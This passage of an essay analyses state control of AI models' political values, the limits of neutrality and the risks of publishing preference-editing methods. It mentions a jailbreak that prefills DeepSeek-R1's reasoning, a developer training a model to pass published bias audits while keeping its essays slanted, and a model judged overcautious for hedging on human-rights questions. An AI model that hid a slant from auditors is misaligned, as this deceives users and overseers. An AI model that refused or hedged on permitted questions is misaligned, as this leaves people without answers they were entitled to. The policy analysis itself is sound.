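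The assessment would be voluntary but open access to state support and public contracts, according to BFM.ru's *В России ИИ можно будет проверить на духовность и нравственность* (2026). The scheme resembles the American approach in offering these incentives and the Chinese approach in using an official list of values. It may not stay voluntary in practice. Xinhua's *Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models* (2026) reports that the government may require state information systems and other sensitive sectors to use only sovereign and national models. The requirements for these models apply from March 2027.

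A national model may contain foreign open-source components. Kuteynikov and Popovets note that Yandex built YandexGPT 5 Pro with the weights of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. A laboratory could therefore certify a model for Russian values even though the model still has restrictions from its Chinese training.

### Can a model be politically neutral?

If neutrality is impossible, every correction installs somebody's politics and differs from capture only in degree. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons to think neutrality is impossible. The political centre is itself a position. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone shares, and staying silent tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Nobody can fully verify neutrality, because an answer's effects are uncertain and the intentions of the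 model's designers are hidden. The technical obstacles are that people select the training data and rate the answers, and that a model that is neutral on average can still be biased in a particular reply.

These arguments rule out perfect neutrality, but they don't imply that all models are equally biased. Fisher and colleagues accept this, quoting the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". They propose eight ways to approximate neutrality. A model can decline a question, give related information without answering, present all reasonable views, or take a side and label the answer as biased. A developer can have the model treat all users alike, have it mirror each user's views, or publish its known leanings. Many models with different leanings can also balance one another.

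Some of these methods, such as refusal, would also be useful to a censor. The Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested in English refused most political requests set in China. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that a refusal may keep members of a minority from learning their rights, and that a model that refuses only one side's questions is biased overall.

Someone also has to decide which questions call for neutrality. In a test of current models, Fisher and colleagues decided that a model should answer questions based on the UN's human rights declaration directly, without presenting several views. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views on 68.8% of them, which they considered too cautious. Many people would agree, but a government that regarded its official values as equally settled could write the same test with questions based on those values.

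Another reply is to aim instead for even-handedness, which means treating opposing views alike. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic wants Claude to treat them "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis". An even-handed model doesn't have to be at the centre of a political spectrum, so a tester only has to compare its answers to matched requests from the two sides, as in Anthropic's test described earlier. Choosing the test still requires judgement, and Anthropic concedes in Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

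Models are more even-handed on some subjects than others. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, had 11 models write texts for and against positions on 14 topics in 16 languages. An AI judge rated 14.5% of the 12,318 pairs as uneven. On gender, immigration and climate change, the share was 25% to 40%, and all 11 models leaned in the same direction. The overall rate is rough, since two other judges gave different figures, but all three agreed on the topics and the direction.

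Amayuelas and colleagues also asked for neutral texts and measured where these fell between each model's own texts for and against. The position shifted with the language of the prompt. Differences related to language explained 62% of the systematic variation, and differences between models only 12%. But 88% of all the variation was between prompts on the same topic, in the same language and to the same model, mostly because of how the researchers worded the request. A developer therefore can't find one neutral point and train the model to stay there. In his memo, Vought allows for a small part of this by noting that agencies will sometimes need test scores in several languages.

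Stray and colleagues offer a definition of neutrality that doesn't depend on a political centre. They measure the average approval of an answer among people on each side of an issue, on a scale from 0 to 1, and call the two averages s₁ and s₂. They discard any answer if another would please one side more without pleasing the other less. Of the remaining answers, the neutral one is the one with the smallest gap between the averages, |s₁ − s₂|.

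Suppose a refusal to discuss a carbon tax scores 0.50 with both supporters and opponents of the tax, while a summary of the arguments for and against it scores 0.68 with supporters and 0.66 with opponents. The refusal is perfectly balanced, but both sides prefer the summary, so the summary is the neutral answer as long as the other candidate answers are more one-sided.

The researchers tested this with 7,434 Americans and 20 contested issues, including abortion and gun control. Every issue had an answer that won high approval from both sides. Answers that gave each side a short paragraph most often did best. The two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than 5% on average, and was less than 10% below their approval of answers that took their own side. Liberals liked the default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama more than conservatives did, which supports the administration's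 complaint. The results also suggest a remedy that doesn't require the government to name a dogma.

This is good evidence that a useful kind of neutrality is achievable, at least for American disputes about values. But approval is a poor guide to facts, and it depends on what people have had a chance to hear. If Norland's newspapers have printed only the ministry's account of Vell for decades, the government's supporters and opponents might both approve of an answer that calls the dockworkers agitators, and that answer could then count as neutral by this definition.

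### What a citizen assembly can justify

Mazeika and colleagues chose an assembly as their target because random selection is meant to limit bias and polarisation, but in their simulation the opinions come from Llama.

Newer models also represent the public badly. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, gave GPT-6 Sol detailed profiles of 640 Koreans and asked it to answer eight policy questions as each of them. Its answers differed from national survey results by about 30 percentage points on average. On a housing question, 98% of the simulated citizens chose a position that 53% of real respondents had chosen. The simulation also got the differences between groups wrong. In 110 comparisons where one group favoured a position more than another, it matched the direction of the difference 49 times and reversed it 51 times. A simulated assembly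 can thus have the right mix of ages and regions and still misrepresent people's opinions.

The design of Mazeika's assembly adds further distortions. The random party labels made a Wyoming rancher and a New York social worker equally likely to be Republicans, and left out independents. The panels were also small. If the public were evenly divided and six citizens voted independently, the chance of a 5–1 or 6–0 result would be

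2 × (6 + 1) / 2⁶ = 14/64, or about 22%

Some of this noise averages out, because each outcome appears in many questions. A bias in Llama's idea of a Republican doesn't average out.

Adding discussion to the simulation might not help. Jang's simulated citizens often changed sides during debates, but in five of the six models tested, groups reached nearly the same positions even when members couldn't see one another's arguments. The researchers also built agents from the records of 498 real respondents to a 2017 Korean poll on two nuclear reactors. These agents reproduced neither the panel's initial opinions nor the way they changed. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, reports that groups of AI models show about a third of the diversity of human assemblies, and concludes that models can support human deliberation but not replace it.

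Even an accurate simulation of an assembly would leave out the members' actual votes and their ability to change their minds or object to the question. Similarly, a perfect election forecast doesn't put anyone in office, because people still have to vote.

Whoever writes an assembly's questions has much of the power over what it decides. Norland's party could convene a fairly selected assembly and ask it to choose between "Foreign owners may spread false news" and "The government licenses newspapers". Most members would probably choose licensing, even if they would have rejected it had the alternative been "Newspapers may publish without a licence".

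A real assembly that was asked a fair question could still endorse the official doctrine. After decades of controlled news, five out of six Norlanders might sincerely vote for licences. The target for a free press would then be the same 0.17 that six party officials produced in the earlier example. To tell the two cases apart, an observer would need to know whether the members had heard the case against licensing and whether a later assembly could reverse the decision. A majority can also choose values that wrong a minority, which would have few seats in a representative assembly.

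### Should a state set a model's values at all?

Some people hold that a state may set values for services its public uses. States already decide what schools teach, and many license broadcasters. If governments don't choose a model's values, a few companies will. These companies are often foreign, and voters can't remove them. Children in a small country may learn its history from models trained in California or Hangzhou. The Russian law reflects this concern. The Moskva news agency's *Госдума приняла закон о поддержке развития ИИ* (2026) lists technological independence and the preservation of traditional values among the reasons for supporting domestic models.

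This argument is strongest when the government answers to voters and sets limits, such as a ban on incitement to violence. It gives much less support to a rule about how a model may describe the Tiananmen protests, because a mandate doesn't make a false account true. It also assumes that the state represents its public, which is disputed when people can't vote the government out.

Others hold that no authority should set political values for a general-purpose tool. People use the same model for homework, medical questions and letters to officials, and political training on one subject can spread to others, so it may affect far more than anyone approved. They also consider a government a poor judge of answers about itself. They would rather have many models with different leanings compete, as newspapers do. Fisher and colleagues include this kind of competition among their eight approximations,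 and warn that regulation could infringe American companies' free-speech rights.

Companies also have authority over models, and competition among them hasn't yet produced much variety. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that most models lean the same way and that users rarely know their leanings. Amayuelas and colleagues tested models from developers in five countries, including China and France, and all were uneven in the same direction on the same three topics, so being free to switch models gives users less choice on those topics than it appears to.

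People on both sides could accept a rule that developers must publish what they have trained a model to favour, since the rule wouldn't prescribe any values. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "Political Nutrition Label" that would show a model's leanings on each subject and where they probably came from, with separate versions for different countries and languages. They leave open whether governments, companies or users should decide what goes on it. A ministry that wrote its own label could call its doctrine neutral, and even an accurate label might not protect readers much. In the earlier budget experiment, people who noticed a chatbot's bias shifted about as far as those who didn't.

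## Does publishing preference-editing methods make capture cheaper?

Researchers who publish a way to edit a model's preferences can't control who uses it. But publication does harm only if it leads someone to do something they couldn't or wouldn't have done otherwise, and it also helps people who look for slanted models and repair them.

### The marginal cost argument

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) apply this reasoning to open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They count only marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people could already do with existing technology. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their method: specify the threat, assess the risk without the release, assess existing defences, gather evidence of the marginal risk, assess how hard that risk is to defend against, and state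 the uncertainties and assumptions.

The same reasoning gives a sum for preference editing. For each actor, let h be the harm that its slanted model would do if nobody intervened, p the probability that the actor builds and releases such a model, and d the share of the harm that other people prevent by detecting or undoing the slant. The expected harm is h × p × (1 − d). Publication changes p to p′ and d to d′, so its effect, added up over all actors, is

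Σ h × [p′(1 − d′) − p(1 − d)]

A positive result means that publication increases the harm from capture. The sum leaves out other benefits, such as removing biases that nobody chose.

A lower price makes an actor more likely to attempt capture only if the actor would pay the new price but not the old one. If a party would pay up to $50,000 for a loyal chatbot, a paper that cuts the cost from $80,000 to $40,000 changes its decision. A ministry willing to spend $10 million would go ahead at either price.

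The numbers in this table are invented, and harm is in arbitrary units.

| Actor | h | p → p′ | d → d′ | Harm before | Harm after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State with its own AI laboratories | 1,000 | 0.90 → 0.91 | 0.05 → 0.06 | 855.0 | 855.4 | +0.4 |
| Small state or party with an open-weight model | 100 | 0.30 → 0.40 | 0.20 → 0.30 | 24.0 | 28.0 | +4.0 |
| Private campaigner | 5 | 0.20 → 0.24 | 0.20 → 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
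| Total | | | | 879.8 | 884.1 | +4.3 |

The large state causes 97% of the expected harm in this example, but the small state or party accounts for nearly all of the increase. The campaigner becomes slightly less harmful because its users can easily leave once someone exposes the slant.

The total is very sensitive to the first row. If publication didn't help the large state, so that p stayed at 0.90, the harm would fall by 5.1 instead of rising by 4.3. A difference of one percentage point in p, which is too small to measure, can therefore determine whether publishing increases or reduces the harm. If publication helped the actors as in the table but didn't help defenders, the harm would rise by 17.7.

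The middle row fits the "Goldilocks zone" described in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020). Publication most helps actors who are skilled enough to apply a method but not to invent it.

There are few real estimates of how publishing preference-editing methods affects the cost of capture. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, most evaluations of open-weight models still don't compare them systematically with what was available before. A direct test would give two teams the same model and doctrine, let only one team read *Utility Engineering*, and compare their results and costs. Until someone runs such a test, the arguments on both sides depend on what was already possible in February 2025, when the paper appeared.

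### Why publication may add little

Methods for fine-tuning a model to take a political side were already public and cheap to use. Rozado had built RightWingGPT for under $300 in computing costs two years earlier, and Chen and colleagues had shown in 2024 that a hundred slanted answers could be enough to shift a model's politics.

The Chinese government didn't need *Utility Engineering* either. Its rules on generative AI took effect in 2023, and DeepSeek released R1, with its restrictions in the weights, a few weeks before the paper came out. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, cite a 2024 report that the Chinese regulator expected each company to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model had to refuse. About half of the questions to be refused concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Even 20,000 is more than the 12,746 questions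 in Mazeika's whole data set. By then the *People's Daily* had also begun to build a "mainstream values corpus" for training Chinese models.

Someone who controls a chatbot may not need to train it to change its answers. Ball and Hackemann describe how Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with from his company's chatbot Grok, on subjects such as left-wing violence. Grok's tone soon changed, apparently because of edits to its system prompt, which cost almost nothing. A government can also ban foreign models, and Ball and Hackemann acknowledge this as a reason to think that alignment methods matter less for censorship than they fear.

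However, Shevlane and Dafoe reject part of this argument. They accept that a paper does less harm if the attacker would have discovered the method independently, which applies to China. But they don't think researchers should excuse publishing because similar work already exists or someone else will soon publish the same thing. Every researcher in a field could say this, and together they might release something that none of them would have released alone. Shevlane and Dafoe want each researcher to ask what the whole field should decide.

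This conflicts with the method of Kapoor and colleagues, which takes existing technology as the baseline. Their method suits judging how much *Utility Engineering* added to what Rozado and others had already published. But decisions about what researchers should do from now on should depend on the combined effect of all such papers, since the small increases in the table could add up.

### What the utility paper adds

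The paper would probably help a would-be censor most by providing a way to measure success. A ministry that orders a loyal chatbot from a contractor would otherwise have to read many answers and argue about whether each is loyal enough. With utility control, it can specify the choices it wants the model to make and check the result on questions the contractor hasn't seen. A numerical target would also let officials state what they want more exactly than they can with the vague rules of delegated enforcement. But the target covers only forced choices, so a contractor could meet it with a model that still writes disloyal essays.

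The target is also compact. Mazeika and colleagues built their questions from 373 outcomes, which make 69,378 pairs. An official could score each outcome and use the Thurstonian formula to calculate a target probability for every pair. Suppose Norland's ministry gives licensed newspapers a score of 1.0 and unlicensed ones −0.4, with a variance of 1 for each. The model should then choose unlicensed newspapers over licensed ones with a probability of Φ(−1.4/√2), or about 0.16. The full list of scores would fit on a few pages, and a new government could change the doctrine by editing them.

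The penalty for changed activations offers some protection against obvious damage, so a party could use it to produce a chatbot that still performs well on everyday tasks. Musk's changes to Grok, by contrast, had embarrassing side effects. Grok praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks after an instruction to be more "politically incorrect".

Two other supposed advantages are less specific to the paper. The first is evidence that political values spread to topics the model wasn't trained on, but the partisan training experiments give better evidence of this, and some of them were made public before the paper. The second is that preference editing can produce a slant that users notice less than a refusal, but ordinary fine-tuning on slanted answers can do the same.

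For a small party, the paper mainly saves planning and supervision. Computing was already cheap, and the party still needs someone who can train a model. Publicity may also introduce the idea to parties that had never considered it. The Center for AI Safety, where Mazeika and several co-authors work, presented the research to a wider audience in its AI Safety Newsletter. *Utility Engineering and EnigmaEval* explains in plain language that AI preferences "can be actively steered".

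### From a paper to a business plan

In 2025, Richard Ren and Bruce Lee, two of Mazeika's co-authors at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote a business plan with two others, *UtilityLens*, for a commercial use of the method. It proposes a service that first measures a client's model and "ultimately rewrites the values" behind its answers.

The schedule put measurement well before editing. The first product, planned for the third quarter of 2025, would rank a model's utilities and flag where they differed from a default ethical baseline. By the end of the year, clients would be able to set their own target profiles. "Utility Control Alpha", planned for late 2026, would fine-tune a model towards a chosen target while preserving its general performance.

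Ren and colleagues expected to spend about $5.5 million in the first year, half on roughly ten scientists and developers and another 40% on computing. Subscriptions would start at around $120,000 a year, and a detailed audit or correction project would cost $75,000 to $300,000. They were willing to publish much of the core code but would keep other software and data private, including their collections of outcomes and their methods for choosing which pairs to test. They note that running the published method on an industrial scale takes considerable engineering skill.

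The plan has the ordinary commercial purpose of helping companies find hidden biases and comply with laws such as the EU AI Act. But it lets the customer choose the target, which its authors present as an advantage, noting that xAI wants different values in its models than OpenAI or Anthropic do. They also list regulators as possible customers and set no limits on what a target may contain.

The service doesn't appear to have reached the market, so the plan is evidence only of what the researchers thought they could sell. If it did exist, it would matter most to the small state or party in the table, because at these prices a party with no machine-learning engineers could order an edited model. The cost estimates also suggest that publishing the method doesn't by itself give anyone a reliable service. A company selling the service could turn customers away, a safeguard that a published paper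 lacks.

### How far the comparison with software flaws holds

Researchers who favour openness often compare AI research with computer security. Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the company that makes it, waits for a patch, and then publishes the details. This tends to improve security because the company can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers might well have found the flaw on their own.

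Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that these conditions hold for much AI research. Many misuses of AI exploit social habits, which are harder to change than code. In their example, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit too useful to give up. Physical systems can also be hard to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system.

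A slanted chatbot's influence relies on people's habit of trusting fluent answers. Warnings partly protected people in some of the earlier experiments but not in others, so even the best available defense for readers is incomplete. Perplexity's retraining of DeepSeek-R1 is closer to a software patch, since it removed the refusals from the weights. But it fixed only one model and left every existing copy of the original unchanged, and people in China who use an approved service can't install it.

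The comparison also fails because of who receives the warning. A software company normally wants to fix a flaw in its product, but in a case of ideological capture, the provider either installed the slant or is obeying the government that ordered it. Warning the provider in advance gives it time to hide the slant better.

Shevlane and Dafoe ask how easily knowledge that helps an attacker can also help a defender. A centrifuge design helps a country make nuclear weapons but doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. Methods for measuring a model's preferences are more evenly useful, because a ministry can use forced-choice questions to check whether its training worked, and an outside auditor can use the same questions to find out what the model now favours.

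But an attacker can use a public test to avoid detection. The researchers who built Grover, a 2019 model that writes fake news articles, also built a detector for its output. When they removed the articles the detector caught, it had more trouble with the remaining ones unless they trained it on many of those. A developer could similarly train a model to answer a published list of A-or-B questions neutrally while its essays remain slanted. To catch this, an auditor would need new questions and a variety of formats, which takes more work than running a standard test.

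Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research increases misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They considered only security, deliberately leaving out wider benefits of openness such as scientific progress and outside scrutiny of laboratories. They wrote in 2020, about fake text and voices, before any chatbot had hundreds of millions of users. Their reasoning still applies well to preference editing, except that the most powerful attackers may also own or regulate the product.

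### Does alignment research help those who want control?

Ball and Hackemann extend the worry to alignment research as a whole. They call its methods "purpose-agnostic tools" because the same technique can make a model withhold bomb-making instructions or historical facts. They consider it misuse to apply such a technique in violation of internationally recognised human rights, or to serve a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see nor challenge the decision.

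In Ball and Hackemann's ranking, the methods that need the fewest resources, such as system prompts and filters, also give a censor the most superficial control. Filtering the pre-training data takes enormous resources but changes what a model knows. Ball and Hackemann concentrate on governments and the original developers because people who fine-tune someone else's model have less money and reach. That focus makes sense for total harm, but in the worked sum, publication changes the behaviour of these less powerful actors most.

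Progress in alignment could also make censorship harder to get around. Naseh and colleagues got past most of DeepSeek-R1's censorship by writing the first few words of its reasoning. Safety researchers are trying to stop such tricks, known as jailbreaks, because criminals use them too. But a training method that resisted every jailbreak would also stop users from getting a model to depart from the official account of Tiananmen, just as it would stop them from getting instructions for making a bomb. Ball and Hackemann report a libertarian argument that jailbreaks are a kind of "freedom insurance", comparable to the VPNs people use to get past a firewall.

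Others worry about AI systems far more powerful than today's chatbots. *The Alignment Trap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that human limitations have always restrained dictators, and that perfectly loyal AI systems could remove this restraint. It suggests keeping alignment research private, as many in the field already recommend for research that makes AI more capable. In *Alignment to Evil*, tetraspace expects that an authoritarian ruler who understood what a laboratory was building would use the army and police to seize it, then direct its AI towards the ruler's own power. In that case, keeping methods secret would offer little protection, since the ruler would have the researchers as well as their papers.

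Several readers of *The Alignment Trap* replied that the alternative is worse, because advanced AI may take power for itself if nobody learns to control it. One would still publish safety research, reasoning that at least one company will develop AI as fast as it can anyway, so better control makes a catastrophe less likely. Another pointed out that different kinds of safety research carry very different risks of concentrating power. For example, demonstrating that AI is dangerous helps a dictator much less than developing a method for making it obedient.

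Ball and Hackemann don't want to stop alignment research either. They mention reports of suicides linked to badly aligned chatbots, criminals' use of AI, and the greater damage that autonomous systems could do. They propose better audits, more competition between models, and public education, and they want researchers to discuss misuse more honestly.

These replies are convincing for alignment research in general but less so for editing political preferences. Preventing an AI takeover requires a model that accepts correction and stays within its instructions, but nobody needs to set the model's view on newspaper licences to do that. Mazeika and colleagues would answer that a model's preferences guide its actions, so developers need to control them. Zhou and Ackerman's finding that models didn't work harder for preferred outcomes weakens that answer and also makes the method less useful to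 a ministry that wants loyal agents.

*Safety isn't safety without a social model* advises researchers to work out who will receive their ideas and how those people will use them. For preference editing, that means considering political parties and regulators as well as other laboratories. The paper offers no general rule for telling helpful research from harmful research.

### What to release, and to whom

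Researchers can release the idea, detailed results, code, data, trained models and easy-to-use tools separately. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that each helps different people. An original idea is most useful to skilled groups, who can write the code themselves. Code helps less skilled groups, and trained models help those who can't afford the computing power to train their own.

| Option | Whom it slows down | Main cost |
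|---|---|---|
| Full release | Nobody | Less skilled actors get a working tool |
| Withholding code or data | Actors with little technical skill | Other researchers find it harder to check the results |
| Releasing measurement before editing tools | Actors who can't develop the editing step themselves | Developers wait longer to correct unwanted values |
| Access for vetted researchers | Everyone outside the approved group | Someone has to decide who counts as trustworthy |

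Mazeika and colleagues came close to full release. Their paper links to code and data for repeating the experiments, and its appendix gives the training procedure down to the learning rate. In the impact statement of the NeurIPS conference version, they acknowledge that others could use the techniques "to instill harmful values", but judge that the benefits outweigh the risks. In that version's checklist, they write that they don't expect any risks from releasing their data or models. The two statements are compatible, since a list of outcomes such as receiving a kayak is harmless even if the method isn't. Still, someone who read only the checklist wouldn't learn about the misuse described in the impact statement. Ball and Hackemann think such statements are often superficial, and they criticise another conference, ICML, for accepting a stock sentence in many cases.

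Withholding code would have protected little in this case, because a competent programmer could rebuild the training program from the published formulas. When OpenAI delayed releasing the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, two master's students at Brown University built and published a copy that year, partly to show that withholding it was futile. Withholding a trained model makes more sense when training is expensive. Graham and colleagues kept their partisan models private, but the models would have been cheap to reproduce from the released data.

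Releasing measurement first is attractive because auditors need it and can use it without changing any model. Khan and colleagues also showed the value of open measurement when they added a neutral option to Mazeika and his co-authors' questions and the ranking of countries disappeared. This weakness might have taken longer to find if the questions had been secret. But the measure of success is also the part of the paper that would help a ministry most. Delaying the editing step would therefore hold back a party that can't train a model, but do almost nothing to stop a government that lacks only a way to check its contractors' work.

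Vetted access works best for what outsiders can't easily rebuild. The Grover team let researchers request the larger weights by email, then published them a few months later. A permanent scheme would need an organisation to choose members and exclude people who share files. That organisation might turn away journalists, independent researchers and dissidents, who have good reasons to look for political slant but often lack a university's backing. A government running the scheme could admit its own contractors and reject its critics.

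Auditors may benefit more from vetted access to commercial models than from editing methods. Ball and Hackemann want developers to share their alignment policies and data with independent auditors. They recognise that this fails if the provider is beyond the law's reach or the state is the censor. They therefore also call for political benchmarks that work without the provider's cooperation and cover more than the American left and right.

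The formulas for the existing method have been public since February 2025, so it is largely too late to decide whether to publish it. Publishing better audits would now do more good than trying to withdraw the formulas. Publication should be decided separately for future methods that would make installed values survive retraining or hide them from the usual tests. Such a method would help the actors in the table succeed and make it harder for anyone else to detect or undo what they had done. Researchers could still describe the weakness in current audits and release a test for it, while limiting the training code to a small group until other people can reliably detect its effects.
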